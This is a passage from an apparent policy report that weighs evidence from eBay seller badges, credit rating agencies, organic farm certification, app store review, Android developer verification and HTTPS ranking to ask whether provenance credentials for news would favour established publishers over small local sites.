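The best evidence about which sellers gain from a certificate comes from eBay. In September 2009, its British site began marking some sellers' listings with a "Top Rated Seller" badge. eBay reassessed sellers on the 20th of each month, so a seller could gain or lose the badge overnight while offering the same goods.

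Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, used these sudden changes to match 16.3 million fixed-price listings from 22,801 sellers. They compared items the same seller had listed under the same title, usually at the same price, with and without the badge. The badge raised the chance of a sale by about 7%, from roughly 27% to 29%. Buyers would pay about 7% more for an item with the badge, or £0.89 at the middle of the price range.

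Sellers with shorter records gained more from the badge. It was worth about 45% more to a seller at the 25th percentile of feedback score, which is roughly the number of satisfied customers minus the number of dissatisfied ones, than to a seller at the 75th. It was also worth about 50% more in categories where few other listings had it than where many did, and almost twice as much in fragmented categories as in concentrated ones. These results suggest that certification helps good but little-known sellers in crowded markets, and Elfenbein and his co-authors conclude that it may make it easier for new, high-quality sellers to enter and grow.

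But none of these sellers was really new. To qualify for the badge, a seller needed at least 100 transactions or £2,000 of sales in the previous year, and at least 98% positive feedback. Half of the sellers had a feedback score above 1,562. The study therefore shows that a badge helps established sellers with shorter records more than those with longer ones, but it gives no direct evidence about sellers in their first month.

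Some of the gains came at rivals' expense. When the share of badged listings in a category rose by ten percentage points, unbadged sellers' chance of a sale fell by 0.4 points. Badged sellers' chance fell by nearly twice as much, presumably because the badge set them apart less.

### What happened when eBay raised the bar

A second experiment came from eBay's American site, where the badge replaced "Powerseller", which was easier to earn. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to about 4%. In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) studied how this affected the entry of new sellers.

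In their model, buyers pay a price equal to the average quality of the seller's group. Suppose equal numbers of sellers have qualities of 20, 60 and 100, and the stricter badge excludes those at 60.

| Seller's quality | Price under the easy badge | Price under the strict badge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 |

When a badge becomes harder to earn, the best sellers gain because they no longer share it with mediocre ones. The worst sellers gain because lacking the badge looks less bad now that decent sellers lack it too. Sellers in the middle lose unless they work harder and win the badge back. Each potential newcomer has a fixed startup cost and enters only if the price covers it, so the model predicts more entry at the top and bottom and less in the middle.

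To test this, the researchers compared about 400 product categories, some of which lost far more badges than others under the new rules. In the first three months, a 10% larger fall in the share of badged sellers led to about 1.2% more entrants. The effect on entry faded after six months, but the entrants' average quality stayed higher through the first year. The best entrants were clearly better than before. Changes among the worst entrants were in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from zero. In *Market Design and Third-Party Certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, Hui said more firmly that a higher bar also brings in more very low-quality sellers.

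If news credentials worked this way, a rare, demanding mark would hurt both unsigned local sites and fake sites less than a common, easy one would.

Most of the entrants, however, were already eBay sellers. According to the *Online Appendix for "Raising the Bar"* (2021), 87% were moving into a new category and only 13% were new to eBay. The rise in entry was about a quarter as large for sellers new to eBay, but no smaller in proportion to their numbers. No new seller arrived with a badge, but existing sellers could bring theirs to a new category, and the categories that lost the most badges attracted more badged sellers from other categories. The equivalent in news is a national newspaper that already has its credentials when it opens a page for the flooded county. Readers may benefit from this kind of entry, but it doesn't weaken incumbents as a group.

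A less demanding certification can help newcomers if it is offered alongside a stricter one. *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, a field experiment on a large shopping site, found that adding an easier tier, which depended less on a seller's history, raised demand for good new sellers.

### A badge for procedure

eBay changed its badge again in 2016, in a way that brings it closer to a provenance credential. It dropped most of the buyers' reports from the criteria and relied on what it could verify about sellers' conduct, such as whether they sent parcels on time and whether they cancelled orders.

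Removing buyers' reports should have helped small sellers, because one unfair complaint weighs heavily on a seller with few orders. Hui, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that small sellers' eligibility for the badge held up better than large sellers' on the day eBay announced the new rules. But large sellers improved their performance more over the following months. They could earn the badge's premium on more sales and spread any fixed cost of improving over more orders.

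Sales then became more concentrated in categories where buyers had been especially critical. The HHI rose by about 8% compared with other categories, and slightly fewer sellers sold anything. The researchers had no group of sellers unaffected by the change, and their published version (2025) says only that sales "seem to" have shifted towards large sellers. They add that the shift might be good for buyers if large sellers were better at improving. They attribute it partly to eBay requiring a minimum number of past sales and certifying sellers rather than individual items. In an interview in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (Sifat and Alam, 2026), they suggested certifying individual listings so that small sellers could earn trust on particular products.

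### From parcels to news

Content Credentials already work more like that suggestion, since they attach to single files. The local reporter could have a trusted camera credential on the first picture she takes with a new phone, even if she has never published a story. In this respect, the news credential is easier for newcomers to get than eBay's badge.

The eBay evidence is less favorable on cost. eBay charged nothing for its badge and gave top-rated sellers up to 20% off their fees. Elfenbein and his co-authors estimate that the badge brought in roughly £1,110 in revenue per certified seller in its first year. The profit would have been smaller, so a charge of a few hundred pounds could have cancelled the gain for many sellers.

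A seller's badge is evidence of how the seller has treated past customers, so it can stand in for a reputation. An identity assertion only connects a picture to the reputation its publisher already has, so established publishers could gain most, the reverse of the pattern on eBay, where sellers with short records did. A camera credential is closer to the badge because it is evidence about the picture itself, whoever took it.

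Ranking also changes who gains. On eBay, the badge both informed buyers and moved listings up the search results. Roughly a fifth of its effect on sales came from the better position. The rest came from what buyers concluded from seeing the badge, and the estimate that sellers with short records gained more covers only that part. A search engine that adds 0.15 to every signed page gives an unknown site no more of a boost than a known one. If readers hardly notice the pin beside a picture, most of the credential's effect will come through the ranking, and the newcomer's advantage will be correspondingly smaller.

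Finally, eBay's buyers find out whether the certifier was right, because they see whether the parcel arrives, and they leave feedback that others can read. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) calculate in *Learning from Online Ratings* that after 25 transactions buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. Buyers can also use feedback to judge whether a badge deserves its influence. After the 2016 change, they valued the badge more in categories where eBay's new measures matched customers' own reports.

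News readers seldom get such feedback, so someone two counties away may read 25 stories about the flood and learn almost nothing about the site. That makes a certificate more valuable to an honest newcomer, who can't build a record quickly. But readers also can't tell whether the certificate tracks quality, and an incumbent whose reporting gets worse can rely on its reputation for much longer than a careless seller could. The town's own residents are best able to judge the local site because they can walk down to the river and look, so they need a credential least.

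## What happened in credit ratings and organic food

Economists studied eBay's badge over months or a few years. Credit ratings and organic labels have existed for decades, long enough to see whether certification keeps protecting early entrants. In credit ratings, the incumbents are the certifiers, three agencies that issue nearly all the ratings. Organic farming has dozens of certifiers, and the problem is that some farms can't afford them.

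### How three agencies became the official list

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. AAA is the best grade, anything down to BBB− counts as "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative", or junk. Investors were once free to ignore these ratings. From the 1930s, however, American regulators prohibited banks from holding speculative bonds and let the rating agencies decide which bonds were speculative. The economist Lawrence White (2009) told the US Senate that this gave private judgments "the force of law".

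In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to use credit ratings in its rules for brokers. It had to decide whose ratings would count, since otherwise a new firm could have sold AAA grades to anyone who paid. The SEC created a category called "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in it. Bank and insurance regulators then adopted the category in their own rules, and in the early 1990s the SEC used it again to set safety standards for money market funds, according to White (2007).

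Over the next 25 years the SEC recognised only four more agencies, according to Competition Policy International, and by the end of 2000 mergers had returned the list to the original three. Other agencies found it hard to gain recognition because an insurer that needed recognised ratings had no reason to use an unrecognised agency, and an agency that nobody used could hardly show that it was nationally recognised.

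### What opening the list changed

Congress tried to open the list with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. An agency can now apply to register, and the SEC has 90 days to accept it or start formal proceedings. The SEC may refuse an applicant that lacks the money or management to do the job, but the law forbids it to regulate the substance of the ratings. In its staff report, the SEC (2025) warns that registration is not a "seal of approval". After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a yearly examination of every registered agency and required federal regulators to remove their reliance on ratings from their rules.

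The list got longer, but the market changed only a little. At the end of 2023, according to the staff report, S&P had 49.96% of all outstanding ratings, Moody's 31.73% and Fitch 12.46%. Their combined share was about 94%, down from 98.8% in 2007, when the agencies began reporting these figures. The HHI for 2023 works out at roughly 3,670, equivalent to fewer than three equal-sized agencies. The big three also took 91.9% of the industry's revenue. In Britain, the three largest agencies have about 92% of turnover, according to the *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024* from the FCA, the country's financial regulator.

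The total hides some real competition, because more than three-quarters of all ratings are on government bonds, where the smaller agencies barely feature.

| Type of borrower or security | Share of the big three | Largest other agency |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 98.9% | KBRA, 0.6% |
| Financial institutions | 88.7% | DBRS, 5.9% |
| Companies | 86.4% | Egan-Jones, 6.7% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | DBRS, 22.9% |
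| Insurers | 58.6% | AM Best, 33.4% |

Smaller rating agencies can grow, but slowly and mostly as specialists. AM Best, which specialises in insurers, has more ratings in that category than S&P does. DBRS and KBRA have established themselves in asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, although part of DBRS's share comes from reclassifying bonds it used to count as government debt. Counts of outstanding ratings include many old ones, so they lag behind changes in the market. The smaller agencies employed about 11% of all credit analysts in 2014 and 19% by the latest count in the report.

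After the first wave of rating agency registrations in 2007 and 2008, the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices* page lists only three more: in November 2012, July 2022 and January 2026.

The entry requirements are part of the reason. An agency that wants to add a category of ratings needs written statements from at least two large institutional investors that have used its ratings for the past three years, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative Proceedings* (2026). This screens out firms with no record, but it also requires newcomers to persuade big investors to rely on ratings that regulators don't yet recognize.

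The order concerns Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995. It is an awkward test case because in 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities, having found that it had overstated its experience in them. Egan-Jones applied to regain both registrations in October 2025. The SEC questioned the investors' statements and the firm's resources, partly because of its examiners' findings in earlier years, and rejected the application in August 2026, according to a press release from Egan-Jones. The refusal may well have been right, but the case still shows that being free to apply does not guarantee entry.

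### The lists that nobody reformed

Investors also keep their own lists of accepted agencies. CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, accepts only the big three's ratings in several of its investment programmes, according to the opinion newsletter Open Banker. The newsletter estimates that similar restrictions at state pension funds affect more than $1 trillion. Even if a smaller agency satisfies the SEC, those funds may be unable to buy a bond that only it has rated.

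One private rule did change, and it greatly helped Fitch, a challenger to Moody's and S&P. Lehman Brothers ran a widely used bond index that separated investment-grade bonds from junk. If Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade, the index used the lower rating and counted it as junk. In July 2005 Lehman began using the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so Fitch's rating determined how the index classified a bond whenever the other two disagreed. No law required this, and Fitch's grades hadn't changed.

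A search engine is in much the same position as Lehman or CalPERS. C2PA can admit many certificate authorities to its Trust List, but if the search engine boosts only signatures from the five it knows best, signatures from the others won't improve a page's ranking.

### Who pays for the rating

Bond issuers usually pay for the ratings on their bonds. This issuer-pays model gives the agency a reason to please the company it is grading. In an April 2007 e-mail, an analyst at one of the main agencies joked that a deal "could be structured by cows" and the agency would still rate it.

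The issuer typically pays only if the agency publishes the rating. An issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can therefore decline it and try another agency, which is called ratings shopping. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models what happens when some investors recognise this and others take ratings at face value.

Suppose a bond is bad and each agency judges bonds correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one agency, the bond has a 20% chance of getting a good rating. With two, it has a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) of getting at least one good rating, and the issuer publishes only that one. If the issuer had to publish both, investors would see two good ratings just 4% of the time, and otherwise at least one agency would warn them. A second agency could therefore inform investors better, but when issuers shop for ratings, it makes a bad bond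 more likely to appear good.

In the full model, the agencies can also inflate their grades, but they risk damaging their reputation if the bond defaults. They are most tempted to do this in boom times, when more investors are trusting and defaults are less likely to expose an inflated rating, and with issuers who bring a lot of business. Under a broad range of conditions, the market is less efficient with two agencies than with one.

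Bolton and his co-authors examine an agreement between New York's attorney general and the three big credit rating agencies, under which issuers paid upfront whatever rating they received. In the model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop for a better one because they can keep a bad rating unpublished. Stopping that requires publishing every rating an issuer requests. Upfront payment may also make agencies less careful, so Bolton and his co-authors want someone to oversee the agencies' methods.

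### When Fitch grew

The growth of Fitch provides a test of the prediction that more certifiers could mean worse certification. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

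Where Fitch gained more of the market, the incumbents' ratings rose, became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and got worse at predicting default. In one test of S&P's ratings, speculative-grade firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn tested whether Fitch had grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, and found that accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. They also projected Fitch's later growth using only its 1995 market shares, so that later events in an industry couldn't be driving the result. Their results fit an explanation based on reputation. Defaults are rare and come years after the rating, so an agency's main reason to be careful is the future profit from a good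 reputation, and a new competitor reduces that profit. Becker and Milbourn also consider ratings shopping, but Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did, so issuers were rarely replacing either of them with Fitch.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, challenge the finding. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. This undercuts the claim that competition inflated ratings more directly than it undercuts the result about predicting defaults. The evidence therefore doesn't prove that competition harms certifiers, but it also doesn't suggest that adding certifiers will improve them.

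Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, has revived the argument. These loans often carry ratings that only the lender sees. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80% of the private ratings on American insurers' investments, according to insurance regulators' figures in the SEC's staff report. These agencies have found a market that the big three don't dominate, and people are asking whether they won it by giving generous ratings. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated. The article is one of six on the subject that ESMA (2026), the European markets regulator, attached to a public response.

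### From bond raters to signature lists

Provenance certification shares some of these features. Companies that want certificates pay the authorities that issue them. A ranking that accepted signatures from only a few bodies would guarantee those bodies a market, as regulators did for Moody's and S&P. Other bodies would get few customers, because their signatures would not change anyone's rank.

The comparison fails in two ways for camera certificates. A credit rating is a forecast that may take years to prove wrong, while a camera's certificate records which product signed a file, and somebody can check that now. Shopping for a lenient authority is also less useful when the question has a definite answer. Such shopping could become a serious problem for lists that judge publishers. If a ranking treated all such lists alike, a site that IPTC had refused could apply to an easier one, and readers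 would never hear about the refusal.

The other difference, which matters more for the local news site, is that a few dominant certifiers can still certify many small organizations. The government bonds that dominate the ratings figures include the debts of many towns and counties, and the flooded town may itself have an S&P rating. Three dominant certificate authorities could likewise serve thousands of small publishers, provided the price was low and the test was fair. Concentration among certifiers makes a high price or an unfair test harder to escape, but it doesn't by itself rank the newspaper above the local site.

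The ratings case does support setting the rules for adding new signers and certifiers before the ranking starts to depend on the list. The SEC opened its list to new entrants 31 years after creating it, when other regulators and investors had already built their own rules around the same three agencies, and the change has had little effect since.

### What the organic label costs a farm

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has enforced a national organic standard since October 2002. It accredits private companies and state agencies to certify farms, and they all apply the same rules, so a farmer who dislikes one certifier can go to another. The burden on farmers comes from meeting and documenting the standard.

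To sell carrots as organic, a farm must keep prohibited fertilisers and pesticides off its land for three years before the harvest. Meanwhile, the farmer bears the costs of organic methods but sells at ordinary prices. The farm must also write a detailed plan of its practices and materials, pass an inspection every year and keep its records for five years. According to USDA guidance, fees range from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, depending on the certifier and the farm's size and complexity.

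Larger farms pay more, but not in proportion to their sales. In this invented example, the big farm has fifty times the sales of the small one but pays five times as much.

| | Small farm | Large farm |
|---|---|---|
| Organic sales in a year | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Certification bill | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Bill as a share of sales | 5% | 0.5% |
| The same after a 75% subsidy, up to $750 | 1.25% | 0.4% |

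The subsidy in the last row is based on the federal cost-share programme, which has reimbursed 75% of a farm's certification costs, up to $750 for each category, such as crops or livestock. The ceiling steers the help towards small farms, and in the example the subsidy removes most of the gap. But it isn't dependable. In 2020 USDA cut the rate to 50% and the ceiling to $500, which would double the small farm's remaining bill from $250 to $500. The money also depends on farm legislation that Congress often passes late, and it doesn't cover the time a farmer spends on records.

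A farm with no more than $5,000 a year in organic sales can call its produce organic without a certificate, as long as it follows the growing rules and keeps records. But it can't use the USDA seal, and other companies can't use its crops as organic ingredients. Congress set the $5,000 limit in 1990 and hasn't raised it, although it would now take more than $12,000 to buy what $5,000 bought then.

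Farmers can also share a certificate. US rules let a group of growers, typically of crops such as coffee or cocoa, hold one certificate if the group runs its own system for checking members. The certifier inspects only a sample of at least 1.4 times the square root of the membership or 2% of it, whichever is higher. A group of 900 growers would need at least 42 outside inspections a year instead of 900. If each visit cost $400, that would come to about $19 per member, plus the cost of the group's own checks. The EU also allows groups, but limits them to 2,000 members and to small farms. One of its tests is whether individual certification would cost a farm more than 2% of its turnover, which directly measures the expense that keeps small producers out.

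The members share the fee, but the group also has to check that they follow the rules. If a few cheat and its checks miss it, the honest members can lose their certificate too. A press association that vouched for fifty local news sites would face the same risk.

### Farms that do without

Some farms follow the organic rules without getting certified. USDA's first national organic survey, for 2008, found 14,540 organic farms. A quarter of them (3,637) were exempt from certification because their sales were under the $5,000 limit. The survey couldn't count larger farms that use organic methods without a certificate, because those farms aren't allowed to call their products organic.

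Researchers have therefore had to treat growing organically and getting certified as separate decisions, as Veldstra, Alexander and Marshall did for fruit and vegetable growers in *To certify or not to certify?* (2014). Strochlic and Sierra (2007) studied California farmers who had given up their organic registration and found that the cost and paperwork of certification were among the reasons. These studies suggest that good producers can lack the mark for reasons unrelated to quality, as the second premise of the entrenchment claim requires. Neither is evidence that the uncertified farmers are worse at growing organic food.

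Lacking the USDA organic seal hurts a farmer less at a farm stall than in a supermarket, because customers at the stall can ask how the farmer deals with aphids, or visit the field. Farmers in New York's Hudson Valley built on this in 2002 when they set up Certified Naturally Grown, a cheaper label for small farms that sell locally. Other farmers carry out most of the inspections. The label works because the buyers are nearby and can find out what it means. It would be of little use to a farm that wanted to sell to a national chain that requires the USDA seal.

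### Whether the label made farms bigger

Certified organic farms are fairly large. USDA's 2021 survey counted 17,445 of them, with combined organic sales of $11.2 billion, or about $640,000 each. The 2022 agricultural census found average sales of about $286,000 for all American farms. This gap doesn't prove that certification favors larger farms, because the census counts any place that could sell $1,000 of farm products in a year, including many households with a few animals, while the organic figure leaves out the smallest sellers, who are exempt from certification.

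Farming has also been consolidating independently of the organic label. Farms with at least 2,000 acres of cropland held 15% of U.S. cropland in 1987 and 36% in 2012, according to *Three Decades of Consolidation in U.S. Agriculture* (MacDonald, Hoppe and Newton, 2018). Certified organic land is less than 1% of American farmland, so organic rules can't have caused that increase.

The evidence that a label helps incumbents is stronger for food companies than for farms. Philip Howard of Michigan State University traced who bought organic brands and found that most of the large food processors' acquisitions came between December 1997, when USDA published its draft standard, and October 2002, when the standard took full effect. A single national definition let a conglomerate buy and sell organic products nationwide without having to earn the trust of each shop's customers. But organic sales were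 also growing very fast in those years, which would have attracted big companies anyway, so the timing is only suggestive.

Organic certification doesn't protect a small producer from being dropped by a large buyer. In 2021 Horizon Organic, a milk brand that Danone then owned, told 89 dairy farms in the north-eastern United States that it would stop buying from them. All of them were certified, but collecting milk from small, scattered farms was expensive. A small news site with valid credentials could likewise lose its place in a news carousel for commercial reasons.

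Small producers sometimes want a stricter rule. Some large dairies used to bring conventionally raised cows into their organic herds year after year, which is cheaper than raising calves organically from birth. Smaller organic dairies campaigned against this for years, and USDA restricted it in 2022. Economists are right to warn that incumbents may set standards too high, but lax standards can also help incumbents if large producers can cut corners more easily.

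The Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which farms and traders had to follow from March 2024, tightened requirements for a different reason. Fraud in long supply chains, especially for imported grain, had embarrassed USDA. The rule requires most brokers, traders and importers to get certified, and certifiers must now make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the operations they oversee each year. The total number of certified operations is a poor guide to the rule's effect on farmers, because it could rise as hundreds of traders joined even if small farms, facing more record-keeping and higher fees, dropped out. Finding out whether that happened requires a count of farms by size before and after March 2024. The total number of signers in a credential scheme can mislead in the same way, since camera makers and software companies can push it up while local newsrooms leave.

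Search results are more like a supermarket than a farm stall. A farmer who is exempt from organic certification can explain the carrots to a customer at the stall, but ranking software would detect only that a site lacked the mark. Exempting a two-reporter site from certification would not help it if the software boosted only sites with the mark. Small sources would need a cheap way to get the mark.

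## What happened in app stores and with web certificates

Apple and Google own the places where most people get apps, and Google also runs the biggest search engine, whereas USDA sets the organic rules but doesn't own the shops. When Apple or Google requires a check before showing an app or a website, developers and site owners often have no alternative. Their record is therefore a closer precedent for provenance ranking than bonds or organic food. App stores have added fees, reviewers and identity document requirements over the years, while web certificates that used to cost money have become free and automatic.

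### What Apple turns away

Apple reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store, and developers pay $99 a year to distribute apps there. In 2025 it reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244 (23%), according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. In 2024 it rejected 25% of 7.8 million submissions, based on figures in 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. People and AI share the review work, and some fraudulent apps still get through, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026).

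Nearly two-thirds of rejections cited the "performance" part of Apple's guidelines, which covers things like crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate descriptions. Only 7% cited safety. Developers can fix most performance faults and resubmit, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. That is under a fifth of all rejections, though one app can be rejected several times before it is approved. The report doesn't break rejections down by size of developer, so we can't tell from it whether small developers are rejected more often.

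Passing the review gets an app into the store but doesn't ensure that customers see it. In an average week of 2025, only 164,436 of Apple's 2.17 million apps, about one in 13, appeared in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Over the whole year, 1,365,649 did. The yearly figure may overstate turnover, because an app could have taken all year to reach 1,000 searches, a small number in a store that more than 460 million accounts search every week.

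Developers can appeal to Apple when it removes their app. In 2025 they filed 26,305 appeals and won 423, or 1.6%. Apple says it had removed most of those apps for fraud or illegality. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell from the success rate whether Apple is also reluctant to admit mistakes.

### A test that only newcomers take

Google Play, the main Android store, has a rule that applies to newcomers by design. Google (2023) announced that developers with personal accounts created after 13 November 2023 would have to test an app with at least 20 people for two weeks before they could apply to publish it. Older personal accounts and business accounts are exempt.

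Google argued that apps whose developers use its testing tools get, on average, three times as many installs as other apps. This doesn't show that testing causes the extra installs, because developers with more money and ambition are also more likely to test. Finding the 20 testers Google originally required is easy for a studio with 30 employees but hard for a student. Android Authority reported that Google cut the number to 12 after independent developers complained. According to Google's help page, those 12 must still stay enrolled for 14 days in a row.

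Google Play then shrank from about 3.4 million apps at the start of 2024 to about 1.8 million by late April 2025, according to counts by the analytics firm Appfigures in Android Authority (2025). The testing rule can't have caused much of this directly, because it blocks new apps but doesn't remove old ones. Google was purging apps that did almost nothing or deceived people, but Appfigures saw the decline begin before that purge formally started in mid-2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google Play slashes app count by nearly half in quality overhaul*. The article mentions another possible cause, an EU rule requiring traders to publish their names and addresses. But Apple enforced the same rule, and PhoneArena reports that the number of apps in its store rose slightly over the same period.

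The 1.6 million lost apps were an unknown mix of spam and legitimate software, so the count can't show whether the check protected users or drove out small developers.

The best evidence on how compliance costs affect newcomers concerns a privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave and that the entry of new apps fell by half. They argue that this matters even if most of the missing apps would have failed, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed, and fewer attempts produce fewer hits. In their model, users in the long run lose about a third of the benefit they got from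 apps.

That result measures the effect of the GDPR, not of app review. The GDPR governs what developers do with personal data and carries large fines, whereas a reviewer can only refuse an app. The result does show that a compliance burden can halve entry in a market full of tiny producers. Requiring credentials would impose the same general kind of burden, though probably a much lighter one.

There is little research on app review itself, and some of it supports review. Stefano Comino, Fabio Manenti and Franco Mariuzzo compared the top 1,000 apps in Apple's and Google's stores at a time when Apple's checks were much stricter. Updates raised downloads in Apple's store but not in Google's, and the researchers suggested this was because Apple's quality control discouraged pointless updates. But the study covered only apps already in the top 1,000, so it is weak evidence of how review affects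 newcomers.

### Identity papers for Android developers

Android has always let people install apps from outside any store, which is called sideloading. In August 2025 Google announced that developers of these apps would have to register too. *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, by Google vice-president Frey (2025), compares the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from the bag search. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. In provenance terms, this is closer to the identity assertion than to the camera credential.

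Google argues that the people behind malware come back under new names after each ban. Using many fake identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, and requiring a government ID for each identity makes it harder. Frey wrote that Google had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than among apps on Google Play. A later Google post raised the figure to 90 times, according to a summary on daily.dev.

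But the 50-fold gap between Google Play and the rest of the internet reflects the combined effect of Google reviewing apps on Play, removing bad ones and, since 2023, requiring developers to identify themselves. Google could have isolated the effect of the ID check by comparing malware on Play before and after 2023, but in the post Frey wrote only that the company had "seen firsthand" how helpful the requirement was.

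Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that Android's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand for apps from participating stores. The rule will begin expanding worldwide in January 2027 and reach every source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

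Developers already on Google Play had almost nothing to do, because Google had already verified most of them. Google's *Android developer verification* says that Play registers 99% of their apps automatically. The work falls on developers who had stayed outside the store. Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes, so for most of them the obstacle is the fee and the identity document rather than the time.

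Google also reports that registered apps make up more than 99% of Android installs. This doesn't show that nearly all developers have registered, because installs are heavily skewed towards famous apps. If ten apps had a million installs each and 990 had a hundred each, the ten would account for 99% of installs, and Google could report 99% coverage even if none of the other 990 developers had registered. Actual registration is far higher than in this example, since developers have registered millions of apps. But a platform that measured credential coverage by share of views could likewise report a high figure while nearly every small site went unsigned.

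The rule has exceptions. Google (2026) describes free accounts for students and hobbyists that need no government ID, and it has since raised the limit on these accounts from 20 devices to 50. Experienced users can also install an unregistered app through an "advanced flow", which has security checkpoints meant to defeat scammers who coach their victims. According to Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, people who want an unregistered app in 2027 will have to wait 24 hours.

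Suppose volunteers in the flooded town write an app that shows which roads are under water. With a hobbyist account, they can install it on up to 50 phones. To reach the whole town, one of them has to register with Google under their own name. Otherwise everyone else has to wait a day for the app, and by then the water may have moved. A delay that seems mild for most software is close to a ban for urgent information, which includes nearly all news.

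### The store that won't ask for names

F-Droid is the most popular store for free and open-source Android apps. Volunteers write many of the apps, and some contributors don't want to give their names to Google. In September 2025, F-Droid objected to Google's rule requiring developers to register. It said that it couldn't force those developers to register, and that registering the apps itself would mean taking over the apps' identities. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the store predicted that the rule would end the project as people knew it. Ticong (2025) reports in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree* that F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called the rule a "choke point".

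F-Droid also disputes the security argument, pointing out that malicious apps turn up in Google Play too and that Android phones already have Play Protect, which can detect and remove them. F-Droid, which calls itself a "safe and secure haven", is a fair counterexample to the idea that safety requires knowing who developers are, since it distributes only software whose source code anyone can read and checks the app rather than the developer. This is a real alternative to Google's approach, though it suits a small catalogue better than millions of apps. By July 2026 the dispute had become bitter, and F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* rhetorically described Google's verification software as a virus on some four billion devices.

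The prediction that F-Droid would die hasn't come true so far. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid announced version 2.0 in September 2026. But the rule hasn't really reached F-Droid yet, because the first phase covers seven big stores and F-Droid isn't one of them, so the prediction won't be tested until 2027.

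In February 2026, 54 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Tor Project, asked Google to withdraw the rule. Their letter, Keep Android Open's *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (2026), makes the entrenchment argument in almost the same terms as this report, that large established players "can more easily absorb such compliance costs". It also lists developers a lower fee wouldn't help, such as activists in countries that criminalise their work and people who can't sign up because of sanctions. Some signatories make rival browsers or app stores and so have commercial reasons to object, but most do not.

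They also fear that a single register would let Google switch off any app on Android. The EFF warned separately, while Google was fighting a court order on rival app stores, that registration could give Google "a new lever" for protecting its store's monopoly. Apple reports that in 2025 it removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, 1,213 of them in Russia, though it removes such an app only in the country concerned. Governments would be at least as tempted to use a register of who stands behind each photograph against photographs they dislike.

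### A small reward for encryption

On the web, browsers use certificates to verify sites and encrypt the connection, and the addresses of sites that have them begin with "https". In August 2014 Google announced that HTTPS would count in a site's favour in search results. A basic certificate then typically cost from about ten dollars a year to well over a hundred, and installing one was fiddly. Free certificates existed, but few small sites used them. Google was therefore rewarding something that large sites could get more easily than small ones.

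Google kept the boost very small, describing HTTPS as a lightweight signal that affected fewer than 1% of searches worldwide and counted for less than good content. Gary Illyes, one of the two Google employees who wrote the announcement, later compared it to a tie-breaker. Peter Meyers of the search-marketing company Moz found that about 7% of first-page Google results used HTTPS before the announcement and about 8% shortly afterwards, which is consistent with a small boost. The share reached about a third by mid-2016, but the slow pace of the rise suggests that it came mainly from sites switching to HTTPS and not from Google reordering its results.

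In the flood example, the local site was ahead of the newspaper by 0.10. A tie-breaker worth 0.01 would not have changed their order, even if only the newspaper had a certificate. Google never tried a strong boost for a paid mark, so the episode doesn't show that one would be harmless.

### When the certificate became free

Two services then made certificates free. In September 2014 the network company Cloudflare gave free HTTPS to all its customers, including those on its free plan, and estimated that this doubled the number of encrypted sites from two million to four million in a day. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority backed by Mozilla, the EFF and researchers at the University of Michigan, opened to the public.

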